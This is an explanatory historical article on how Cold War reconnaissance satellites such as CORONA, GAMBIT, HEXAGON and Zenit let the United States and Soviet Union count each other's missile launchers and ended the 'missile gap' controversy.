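# Mutual transparency of nuclear arsenals through reconnaissance satellites

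## What could the rivals know of each other's nuclear forces before satellites?

A reconnaissance satellite photographs the ground, or picks up radio and radar signals, as it orbits the Earth. During the Cold War, which lasted from the late 1940s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union used such satellites to watch each other's nuclear weapons. The United States recovered its first usable pictures of Soviet territory from orbit in August 1960, and the Soviet Union began flying its own photographic satellites in 1962. Each government could soon count most of the other's missile launchers, meaning the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire missiles. This condition is called mutual transparency, in which two adversaries can each see a large part of the other's arsenal, whether or not the other consents.

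In arms control, monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing, for instance by photographing a missile base every month. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. National technical means are a state's own intelligence systems, chiefly satellites, which it uses to check a treaty without the other side's help. In the 1950s the two countries monitored each other, often badly, but there was no verification because they had no treaty limiting their nuclear arms.

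### Nuclear forces and the fear of surprise attack

In the early 1950s, countries relied on bombers to deliver nuclear weapons. A bomber needs hours to reach another continent, fighters can shoot it down, and its commanders can call it back. A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) makes the trip in about half an hour, and in the 1950s nobody could defend against one in flight. Submarines can also fire ballistic missiles, from positions the enemy has trouble finding.

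A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, in the hope of preventing retaliation. A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that can survive such an attack and strike back. If a country has a second-strike force and its rival knows it, the rival has little to gain by striking first.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a state has 100 missiles at fixed sites and cannot tell whether its enemy has 50 missiles or 200. Each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the site it is aimed at. About 75 of the state's missiles would survive an attack by 50, but only about 25 would survive an attack by 200, with two aimed at each site. A planner who wants 75 survivors has to assume the enemy has 200, and so needs roughly 167 missiles instead of 100. The enemy, hearing of the larger force, can make the same calculation. Both sides then build more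 than they need, even if neither is planning an attack.

In a memorandum of May 1960, Allen Dulles, who directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), wrote that "half knowledge" of the Soviet Union had left the United States at constant risk of either exposing itself to attack or wasting money on the wrong preparations. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), a history written for the agency, quotes the memorandum.

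The same fear led some Americans to consider a more dangerous response, striking the Soviet Union first. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) recounts in *Cold War in Space* that President Harry Truman seriously considered this around the time of the Korean War, while the Soviet Union was still relatively weak. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, urged him to authorise reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory and to consider a first strike. The requests were connected because planning such a strike requires knowing where the targets are.

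An observer may want to know how many weapons a rival has, what those weapons can do, and what the rival intends to do with them. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another. A photograph of a launch pad helps with counting weapons, but evidence of their performance, including a missile's range, accuracy and preparation time, mostly has to come from test flights, documents or people. Intentions belong to a handful of leaders, who can lie about them or change their minds. Muszyński-Sulima assumes, as "realist" scholars of international relations usually do, that no state can know another's intentions and that each must therefore judge by capabilities. That is too strong as a general rule, because a country that calls up its reserves reveals something about its intentions. American agencies in Truman's time made the opposite mistake, judging Soviet intentions while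 knowing little about Soviet capabilities. In 1950 the CIA warned him of Soviet preparations for "major hostilities" in the near future, when it had hardly any hard evidence about Soviet forces.

### A closed country

The Soviet Union kept its bombers, missiles, submarines and nuclear weapons plants secret. The authorities barred foreigners from most of the country, and the secret police punished citizens who talked to them. For some regions, the best maps the United States had predated the 1917 revolution. From the late 1940s the United States sent in agents with forged papers, but the Soviet security service caught most of them, and the effort ended in 1954. In a 1946 report on Soviet military capabilities, American intelligence had described any such work as "educated guesswork" at best, and Muszyński-Sulima points out that policy was based on such guesswork for years.

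Much of what the Americans did know came from Germans. Interrogators questioned prisoners of war returning from Soviet camps and scientists whom the Soviet Union had taken after the war and was now releasing. These people knew only fragments, and there would be no new sources of this kind once the last of them had come home. Émigrés helped analysts understand how Soviet missile work had begun, but *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, explains that they could say little about the work then under way.

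Instruments provided better information, but only about missiles under test. A large American radar at Diyarbakir in Turkey tracked missiles launched from Kapustin Yar, a test range north of the Caspian Sea. Listening posts and aircraft recorded telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends during a test flight, which engineers can use to infer its performance. In June 1959 two American aircraft flying along the Soviet–Iranian border picked up the telemetry of a Soviet ICBM 80 seconds after launch, the first time anyone had caught it so early in flight. Analysts could learn from such data how a missile flew, but not how many others stood ready elsewhere.

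Before satellites, the United States could rarely photograph places deep inside the Soviet Union. American military aircraft flew through gaps in the Soviet radar network, and one went 450 miles inland to photograph the Siberian town of Igarka. In April 1950 Soviet fighters shot down an American naval patrol aircraft over the Baltic, and from then on they attacked aircraft that came near the border. The US Air Force also sent 516 balloons with cameras drifting across the Soviet Union in a project called Genetrix. It recovered 54, and 34 of those produced useful photographs.

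Moscow could learn about American forces much more easily than Washington could learn about Soviet ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) estimated that anyone could photograph 99 percent of American territory from a hired private plane, and assumed the Russians had long since done so. Soviet intelligence also had people inside the American government. The shortage of information was mainly an American problem, and this shaped the response to the first serious proposal to end it.

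### Open Skies

Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, made that proposal on 21 July 1955 in Geneva, at a meeting with the Soviet, British and French leaders. Under it, the two powers would give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and facilities for aerial photography. Each side could take whatever pictures it chose and carry them home to study. In his speech, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) conceded that nobody had found an inspection method that could make certain nuclear weapons were eliminated. His proposal had the narrower aim of guarding against a great surprise attack.

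The 1956 magazine article argued that an aggressor needs surprise to destroy the victim's means of retaliation, so without surprise there is no rational motive for a major war. It added that inspectors would have to identify and locate every relevant weapon at the outset, and would need assurance that nobody was secretly building significant numbers of new ones. ICBMs would soon add a further difficulty, because occasional photographs can reveal airfields and launch pads under construction over months but cannot warn of a missile half an hour from its target.

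Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, replied on 4 August that both countries were so large that either could hide anything it liked, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries. The United States added overseas bases to the plan within weeks, but Soviet objections hardened. Soviet officials now argued that aerial photography would identify targets for the American air force, and that the Americans wanted "control without disarmament". Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, would consider aerial photography only in the final stage of a disarmament process that was to end with a ban on atomic weapons, a stage neither government expected to reach.

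In November 1956, the Soviet Union proposed allowing aerial photography up to 500 miles either side of the line dividing East from West in Europe, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*. Measured from the border between the two Germanies, the zone's eastern edge would have been close to the Soviet frontier. The flights would therefore have covered the armies facing each other in central Europe but not the Soviet interior, where the missile ranges were.

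One reason the Soviets guarded their interior so stubbornly was that the Americans stood to learn a great deal from openness, and the Russians very little that they could not already find out. Khrushchev's son Sergei gave another in American Heritage's *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He wrote that his father, by then the dominant figure in the Soviet leadership, feared the West might be tempted into a nuclear strike if it learned how weak its opponent was. Western governments took the refusal as a sign that Khrushchev was hiding something dangerous, but by his son's account he was hiding weakness. Sergei was a loyal son writing long afterwards, but his account fits the small missile force that American satellites later found. With men like LeMay giving advice in Washington, the fear was not absurd.

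### The U-2 flights, 1956–1960

Eisenhower had authorised the U-2 in late 1954, months before Geneva, without waiting for Soviet consent. The jet cruised at around 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. He worried that losing a military aircraft deep inside the Soviet Union could lead to war, so he gave the programme to the CIA, with civilian pilots. The first U-2 crossed Soviet territory on 4 July 1956. The CIA had expected it to pass almost unnoticed, but Soviet radar crews tracked it from the beginning and Moscow sent a protest.

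The early flights dispelled the "bomber gap", the American belief that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range bombers. Attention then turned to missiles. On 28 August 1957, a week after a successful Soviet ICBM test, a U-2 flew directly over the launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and its photographs showed a single launch pad. Another flight that month passed over the Semipalatinsk nuclear testing ground four hours before a half-megaton explosion. It photographed the aircraft that was about to drop the bomb, though nobody knew this at the time.

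Such pictures went out of date, and Eisenhower was slow to allow new ones. He approved each flight personally, and in March 1958, after a Soviet protest, he stopped them for sixteen months. No U-2 photographed Tyuratam again until 9 July 1959, when the site still had one working pad and two more under construction. For almost two years, while American politicians argued over a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, their government had no new pictures of the only place it knew Soviet ICBMs were launched from.

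In early 1960 Dulles pressed for more flights to settle that argument. The first Soviet ICBM was so large, and its liquid fuel so awkward to supply, that his analysts thought crews could operate it only near a railway, and at Tyuratam the tracks ran up to the pad. U-2 pilots could therefore search along the railway lines instead of the whole country. A flight on 5 February found a new type of bomber but no missile sites. The Air Force still insisted that the Soviet Union had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that it had deployed any.

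The photographs could not settle the matter because they covered too little ground. By Pedlow and Welzenbach's count, U-2s made 24 deep flights over the Soviet Union, the last of which did not return, and photographed more than 1.3 million square miles, about 15 percent of the country. Planners chose the areas carefully and included the main test ranges and nuclear sites, but the flights still missed most of the areas where missiles might have stood. As Bird and Bird put it, American intelligence had to prove a negative. To show that there were no missile bases beyond those it had found, it had to look everywhere one could be.

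The flights also bore out the Soviet complaint that Open Skies would help the United States find targets. Until then, most American information on targets had dated from the Second World War or shortly after. The U-2 photographs that reassured Eisenhower about Soviet bombers also gave American bomber crews the positions of known targets and many new ones. Pedlow and Welzenbach count this among the programme's greatest contributions.

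Dulles also wrote in his memorandum that knowing what military preparations the Soviet Union had made allowed the United States to judge its intentions, treat its threats as rhetoric and call the bluff. He was defending his programme weeks after losing it, and the claim goes a little further than the evidence. Photographs without signs of preparation can show that a government is not ready to carry out a threat soon, but not whether it would like to.

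In February 1960 Eisenhower told advisers that his reputation for honesty was his one great asset for the coming summit in Paris, and that the Russians could ruin it by displaying a captured aircraft in Moscow. He still allowed two more flights. The second, flown by Francis Gary Powers, left Pakistan on 1 May on the first attempt to cross the whole Soviet Union from south to north. Soviet radar picked him up before he reached the border. Four and a half hours into the flight, an anti-aircraft missile exploded just behind his plane near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. Powers parachuted to the ground, where local farm workers detained him.

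Washington assumed that the pilot was dead and announced the loss of a weather plane. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive and had admitted to spying. At the Paris summit on 16 May Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower refused, though he promised that the flights would not resume, and the summit collapsed. U-2s never flew over the Soviet Union again. That August the first fully successful American reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

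## How did satellites make missiles countable?

The satellite that succeeded in August 1960 belonged to CORONA, a secret joint programme of the CIA and the US Air Force. Twelve earlier missions had failed because of faults in the rocket, the satellite or the recovery system, and a thirteenth had worked but carried no film, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *CORONA*. (The National Reconnaissance Office, or NRO, has run American spy satellites since 1961.) The fourteenth spent a day in orbit and returned 3,000 feet of film covering 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. European Security & Defence's *The black world of US spy satellites* (2024) lists 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites among its targets. The pictures were coarse. A picture of the airfield at Mys Shmidta in north-eastern Siberia shows little more than the runway and the parking apron.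 Counting missiles required sharper cameras and a good deal of work on the film after its return.

### From orbit to a number

American photographic satellites flew near the poles, about 100 miles up, and circled the Earth roughly every 90 minutes. Because the Earth turned beneath them, each pass crossed a different strip of ground, and after some days the strips covered most of it. Controllers programmed the camera in advance to operate over chosen areas. According to the National Reconnaissance Office, an average CORONA frame covered about 10 miles by 120.

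The exposed film wound into a heat-shielded capsule. On command, the capsule separated from the satellite, fell back into the atmosphere and opened a parachute, and an Air Force plane caught it in mid-air over the Pacific. Recovery did not always work. In January 1968 one satellite took pictures for ten days, but the capsule's parachute failed and nobody ever saw the film. After a successful catch, technicians still had to develop the film before it went to Washington, which could take several days with the early CORONA satellites, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*.

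In Washington the film went to the National Photographic Interpretation Center. *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012) puts its staff at more than 1,000 by 1963. Interpreters searched the film for anything new and compared known sites with earlier pictures. *The Moon in the crosshairs* (Day and Siddiqi) describes one interpreter reaching a frame of the Tyuratam launch site, which he had seen hundreds of times. The mission number, date, orbit and frame number ran along one side of the film, so he could tell exactly when the camera had passed over.

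Interpreters also measured what they saw. An object's height is the length of its shadow multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun 30 degrees up, a 17-foot shadow means an object about 10 feet tall. The NRO put one later type of satellite into an orbit that kept the sun at the same angle on every pass over a given place. Shadows then stayed the same between passes, so an extra shadow meant new construction.

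For each launch complex, the interpreters noted its position, the number of launchers and how far construction had progressed. Analysts checked these notes against earlier missions and other intelligence, then added up the launchers. They counted launchers rather than missiles because a closed silo looks the same from above whether or not it holds a missile, and because spare missiles can be stored out of sight in a shed. In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said that space photography alone had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, because "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has", although the known figure was the number of launchers.

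### Wide search and close look

Ground resolution is the size of the smallest object that an image can show distinctly. Better film, a steadier spacecraft or a lower orbit can improve it, but the most direct way is to use a lens with a longer focal length, which projects a larger image onto the film. CORONA's lens had a focal length of 24 inches, so from 127 miles up, each inch of film covered about 5.3 miles of ground. With a 77-inch lens at the same height, an inch of film would cover only 1.6 miles, and everything on the ground would appear about three times as large. A longer lens also narrows the view, so the United States at first flew separate satellites for searching and for looking closely.

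The CORONA satellites did the searching, flying 145 missions in just under twelve years. Their photographs improved until they could show buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks, but few technical details.

GAMBIT, which first flew in July 1963, had a 77-inch lens. Its original goals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A “Rifle” in Space*, included locating suspected ICBM sites and describing the missiles in more detail. Its second mission photographed only ten priority targets, but the best pictures had a resolution of 2.5 feet, about as good as a U-2's. An improved version with a lens more than twice as long followed in 1966, and American analysts were soon using its pictures to count military vehicles by type and model.

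CORONA found new installations in the Soviet Union, and GAMBIT photographed them in detail on later missions. Analysts could use GAMBIT's pictures to calculate capabilities such as a missile's range or how much a bomber could carry.

HEXAGON replaced CORONA and came close to handling both wide-area search and close inspection. Its cameras could pick out objects less than two feet across while covering a band of ground 370 nautical miles wide, about the distance from Washington to Cincinnati. Its 19 missions produced 877 million square miles of photography, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *HEXAGON KH-9 Reconnaissance Satellite*. After the first capsule's film was processed in 1971, a representative of the interpretation centre reportedly said, "My God, we never dreamed there would be this much, this good!" The NRO kept flying GAMBIT as well. McDonald and Widlake explain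 that HEXAGON mainly helped analysts count Soviet missiles, while GAMBIT helped them work out what those missiles were like.

The KH-11, also called KENNEN and launched in December 1976, used electronic sensors instead of film and sent its images down by radio. The Space Review estimates that someone at the Pentagon could see a picture of Moscow within about an hour, while the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts the delay at minutes. The sensors also worked better than film in dim light, which is useful over the northern Soviet Union in winter. But the KH-11 photographed only a small area at a time. After the Gulf War of 1991, years after the last HEXAGON had stopped operating, a congressional report compared the lack of wide coverage to "searching New York City by looking through a soda straw". The Space Review's *GAMBIT vs KENNEN* quotes the report to explain why the United States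 kept flying film satellites until the mid-1980s.

The delay in returning film from orbit hardly mattered for counting silos, because a silo that took a year to build would still be there when the film capsule came down. Film was much less useful for warning of an attack or following a crisis, which could be over before anyone in Washington saw the pictures.

### The Soviet satellites

The Soviet Union built its first reconnaissance satellite, Zenit, at the same time as the Vostok spacecraft that carried Yuri Gagarin. The two looked nearly the same, but Zenit had cameras in place of the cosmonaut. The first launch, in December 1961, failed when the rocket's upper stage shut down early, according to Orbital Focus, a spaceflight reference site. Successful flights followed in 1962, and the Soviet military formally accepted the system in 1964.

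A Zenit-2 flew for about a week and photographed the United States and other areas of interest, much as the early CORONA satellites photographed the Soviet Union. LePage explains in *Vostok* that the whole cabin then came down by parachute with the cameras inside, so that engineers could reuse them. The cabin also carried an explosive charge to stop a foreign power from getting the film if it landed in the wrong place. In *History of Russian Photo-Reconnaissance Satellites Outlined*, Chuprin (2004) describes a cabin that came down in the Volga in April 1968 and sank within 42 minutes. Witnesses heard an explosion, and navy divers or salvage crews may have recovered a small part of the film.

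The Soviet Union had launched 81 of these satellites by May 1970. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia copied from Wikipedia, each camera had 1,500 frames, each covering a square 60 kilometres on a side. That comes to 5.4 million square kilometres, a little over half the area of the United States. Chuprin's article gives the same figure, though its English translation has "square metres", an obvious slip. The encyclopedia gives a ground resolution of 33 to 49 feet but notes that unofficial sources claim much better. A second type, Zenit-4, carried a much longer lens, so the Soviets, like the Americans, had one type of satellite for wide coverage and another for close looks.

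| Satellite | Ground resolution | Area covered | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA, 1960–72 | 40 feet at first, 5–7 feet by the end | 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory on the first successful mission | A day in orbit at first, then several days | National Reconnaissance Office; The Space Review |
| GAMBIT, 1963–84 | 2–2.5 feet at best in the early years, eventually about 4 inches | Chosen targets only: ten on the second mission, 49,372 on a late one | Days in orbit at first, weeks later on, then processing | McDonald and Widlake; The Space Review |
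| HEXAGON, 1971–84 | About 2 feet | About 46 million square miles per mission | Up to a month or so in orbit, with four capsules in an average mission of 124 days, then processing | National Museum of the U.S. Air Force |
| KH-11, from 1976 | About 1 foot (design goal) | A small area at a time | Minutes to an hour or so | The Space Review; The Space Review |
| Zenit-2, 1962–70 | 33–49 feet, perhaps better | About 2.1 million square miles per flight | About eight days in orbit, then processing | Chuprin; Knowledge (XXG) |

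Historians know much less about how Soviet interpreters read their photographs because, as Muszyński-Sulima notes, the Russian archives are still mostly closed. If the published resolution is right, a Zenit-2 photograph could show a missile complex under construction but few details of the launchers. That would have been less of a handicap than it sounds, because Soviet intelligence could locate American bases by other means, whereas the United States had to find Soviet bases from scratch.

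### Why silos were easy to find

A missile silo is a concrete-lined shaft with a heavy lid, built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion. A structure that strong is hard to hide. Its builders have to dig a deep pit, pile up the earth and pour a great deal of concrete. They also need roads for heavy vehicles and, in remote areas, barracks for the workers. The roads and fences remain after construction ends. A launch complex with several silos therefore covers a large area in a recognisable pattern, which an interpreter may spot in a photograph too coarse to show the lids.

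The first clue to a new launch site often appeared well before any launcher did. In the summer of 1963, a GAMBIT satellite photographed new barracks at Tyuratam for the workers who would build an enormous launch site for the Soviet Moon rocket. Day and Siddiqi identify these barracks as the first sign of the project. Interpreters who found such barracks could follow the work in photographs from every later mission.

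Slow construction also gave satellites many chances to photograph a silo. CORONA flew about once a month on average. If cloud, darkness and gaps in coverage left only a 30 percent chance of a clear picture of a given place on each mission, a single mission would probably miss a silo under construction. But if the work took a year, the chance that all twelve missions would miss it would be 0.7¹², or about 1.4 percent. The true figure would be higher in places where cloud or winter darkness lasts for months, because one missed picture there makes the next miss more likely. Later missions could still photograph the completed silo, since it stayed in the same place.

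### What radio signals added

A photograph of a silo with its lid shut shows little about the missile inside. To learn more, American analysts relied heavily on telemetry from test flights, which can include the missile's acceleration, engine pressure and rate of fuel use. Thrust equals mass times acceleration, so if the thrust stays the same while the measured acceleration doubles, the missile must have lost half its mass. By tracking the mass through the flight, analysts can estimate the weight of the missile's fuel and payload, and from these how far it can carry a warhead of a given weight.

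The United States recorded these signals from listening posts on land and from ships and aircraft beneath the paths of the falling warheads. In the late 1960s the CIA was also developing a satellite called RHYOLITE to pick them up from space. Other small satellites intercepted signals connected with Soviet missile defences.

To estimate what the whole Soviet force could do, analysts had to combine photographs with telemetry from missile tests. They counted the launchers for each missile type in the photographs and judged the type's performance mostly from its tests. Telemetry was the easier source to lose because Soviet engineers could change or disguise the signals, while they could do little to disguise a field of half-built silos. By 1969, American officials were worrying about losing telemetry in this way.

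### Proving a negative

A clear photograph of a silo shows that it exists, but it is harder to show that there are no others. The U-2s had photographed too little of the country to do that. Even with satellites, cloud always hid some of the country and interpreters could miss silos, so analysts still had to judge how much an incomplete search could rule out.

Suppose someone claims the Soviet Union has 200 hidden launchers in 20 complexes of ten. Satellites have photographed half the land where the complexes could be, and interpreters have a 90 percent chance of recognising any complex in the photographs. The chance of finding any particular complex is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance of missing it is 0.55. The chance of missing all 20 is 0.55²⁰, or about 6 in a million, so finding none would all but refute the claim even though the search covered only half the land.

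Now suppose the claimed hidden force is smaller, with only two complexes and 20 launchers in total. The probability that both complexes escape detection is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. An analyst who has found nothing has some reason to doubt this claim, but could not responsibly dismiss it. Ruling out a small hidden force takes much more searching than ruling out a large one.

More coverage reduces the chance of missing a complex, but only up to a point. McDonald and Widlake report that HEXAGON missions photographed about 80 percent of their main target area free of cloud. If interpreters again recognise 90 percent of what they see, such a mission has a 0.28 probability of missing a single complex and a probability of about 0.08 of missing both of two complexes. Even if the satellites photographed every square mile, there would still be a one in ten chance that interpreters failed to recognise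 a single complex.

All this assumes that each complex escapes detection independently of the others. A government trying to hide them would do its best to make that assumption false, for example by putting all 20 in a region that was usually under cloud or using the same disguise for every one. If the disguise works at one complex, it will probably work at the others. In the extreme case, where either all the complexes escape or none do, the chance that all 20 stay hidden is 0.55 instead of 6 in a million. Richard Helms, who directed the CIA from 1966 to 1973, reportedly had a similar worry. He was not sure that satellite photographs would be enough to expose "Potemkin village" deceptions, named after the fake settlements that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

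Repeated photography made a deception on that scale harder, because the builders would have had to keep it up through months of digging and deliveries. In 1968 an American intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. According to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review, the analysts could say this because they were confident that CORONA would have photographed any new complex. That confidence was reasonable for silo complexes, but it would not have been for a few missiles carried on vehicles, which need no excavation and can move between satellite passes.

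## How did satellite photographs end the missile gap?

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had no ICBM in service. Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. They called this shortfall the missile gap. It was mainly a forecast, so it was hard to disprove with evidence about the present.

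### A forecast of 500 missiles

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the president the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, and any agency that disagrees can say so in a footnote. The estimate of November 1957 predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces this number to the bomber gap. Analysts had worked out that the Soviet Union would want about 500 bombers to hit its likely targets in the United States. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force Intelligence used the same number for missiles.

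In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, the future president expected the missile gap to be most dangerous between 1960 and 1964 (Kennedy, 1958). He accepted that the United States would still be able to devastate the Soviet Union in those years, but he worried that a country unwilling to strike first could use only the weapons that survived an attack.

Khrushchev encouraged these fears. In February 1959 he said the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and CIA analysts who studied his statements that year accepted this as fact.

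Soviet missile tests cast doubt on the forecast that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs in place within a year or two. By the summer of 1958 the United States had detected only six tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told Allen Dulles that the real number must be much higher, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service. Lanphier was right that six tests were too few for such a rapid deployment, but a search of the intelligence found no missing tests, and it was the forecast that turned out to be wrong. A panel of experts advising the CIA expected 30 to 40 tests in total by July 1959. When it met that August, it learned of 25 and concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than rushed.

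Dulles took lower forecasts to a closed Senate hearing in January 1960. The chairman, Senator Lyndon Johnson, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. A week earlier, the defence secretary had said that the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. To sceptical senators, this sounded like a way to make the threat disappear by redefining it. Dulles answered that he also had new evidence, but he had little that bore directly on deployment.

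By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that their estimate gave three possible Soviet programmes and recorded which agencies supported each. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy expected 50 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. Their forecasts for mid-1963 were 200, 400 and 700 respectively. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the State Department's text of the estimate, states that analysts could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test ranges. They had relied partly on general reasoning about what Soviet planners would want.

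### Why every forecast was too high

The Soviet Union actually had four operational launchers in mid-1961. Kaplan attributes the errors largely to competition for money. The Air Force ran the American bombers and was building the land-based ICBMs. A large Soviet missile force would give it more targets to hit and more losses to allow for, which helped justify a bigger Air Force. The Army and Navy competed for the same budget, so they had reason to prefer low estimates. At Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, the intelligence officer George Keegan claimed in briefings that the Soviet Union had hidden missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

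These interests match the ranking of the forecasts, but they cannot explain why every forecast was too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast was almost 40 times the true figure. Even the Army and Navy forecast about twelve times the true number, and other agencies distrusted their low forecasts because the motive for them was obvious.

All the agencies wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the missile it kept testing. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) calculated that one large factory could have built 200 to 300 ICBMs by mid-1961. But the first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and used fuel that crews could not leave in its tanks for long. Soviet leaders decided to field very few and wait for a smaller successor. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, a note for President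 Kennedy that September, Cabell (1961) admitted that the CIA had wrongly assumed a steady build-up of the SS-6.

Analysts also struggled to interpret the lack of evidence. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and he could find no trace of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. U-2s had photographed only a small part of the Soviet Union, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

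### CORONA and Penkovsky

The first successful CORONA mission, in August 1960, returned no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. The next, in December, photographed a suspected missile base at Plesetsk in northern Russia, but the pictures were too poor to confirm what it was.

The CIA then gained a well-placed human source, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. He had offered his services in August 1960 and first met British and American officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge ICBM programme when it was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because its leaders could direct the entire economy towards building them.

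Penkovsky's report, dated 16 May, seems to have had little immediate effect on the CIA's numbers. The agency had already cut its figure for mid-1961 to 50–100 by 8 May, according to its briefing notes, and it gave the same range in the estimate of 7 June. This caution was reasonable, because Penkovsky was passing on what senior officers believed, and he might have been misinformed or a Soviet plant.

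Much better photographs arrived over the summer. Interpreters had learned that Soviet bases closely resembled the installations at the test ranges, so they knew what to look for. They identified new ICBM complexes under construction and found that many suspected sites were unrelated to ICBMs. On 21 September the agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers for the whole Soviet ICBM force, which they did not expect to grow much in the coming months. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose history of the episode also appears in Bird and Bird, treat this estimate as the end of the controversy.

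The photographs still fell short of proof. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the United States had good information on just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. This made a force of 200 very improbable, but a few complexes could still have escaped detection, and the estimate's upper figure of 25 allowed for that. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places nobody had suspected. The Air Force disagreed with the estimate and put the number at about 50 launchers. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961, which showed that unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of missiles.

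| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 | Bird and Bird |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | CIA |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | Bird and Bird |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | State Department |
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 4 | Bird and Bird |

*Estimates of operational Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961. The CIA and Army–Navy figures for September 1961 refer to that month.*

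Parkinson and Potter give most of the credit to the satellites and judge that Penkovsky's word alone could not have closed the gap, and the dates support them. But photographs of empty countryside could not explain why a country that had successfully tested an ICBM in 1957 still had so few in 1961. Penkovsky's claim that the Soviets were bluffing helped explain this, as did evidence that Soviet engineers were now testing two newer missiles. Both made it easier to believe that the bases missing from the photographs did not exist. The agencies later established that the Soviets had only ever deployed the SS-6 at four launchers at one complex, a finding recorded in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

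### Telling Moscow

Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, published the estimate's main conclusion. He wrote that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs, too few to consider a surprise attack. The timing was useful to the US government because Khrushchev was threatening to end Western access to West Berlin, and East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August.

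On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States could answer a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. In the excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he listed American weapons in some detail, including 600 heavy bombers, but gave no count of Soviet missiles.

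Gilpatric later explained that he wanted the speech to convince Moscow that the United States would stand firm over Berlin and to persuade European allies to strengthen their non-nuclear forces. He recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that Kennedy had read the text beforehand.

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead. They first reached that view by comparing the two sides' weapons as a whole, not from satellite photographs. McNamara told reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. By October the administration had a much firmer estimate and could make the claim deliberately,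 in the middle of the Berlin crisis.

### Did the count calm the arms race?

Johnson, who had questioned Dulles so sharply in 1960, was president when he praised space photography in Tennessee in March 1967. He said the United States now knew how many missiles the enemy had and that its earlier guesses had been far off. He added that it had built things it did not need and harboured unnecessary fears. Newspapers reported the remarks, and an NRO document later listed them among recent public disclosures.

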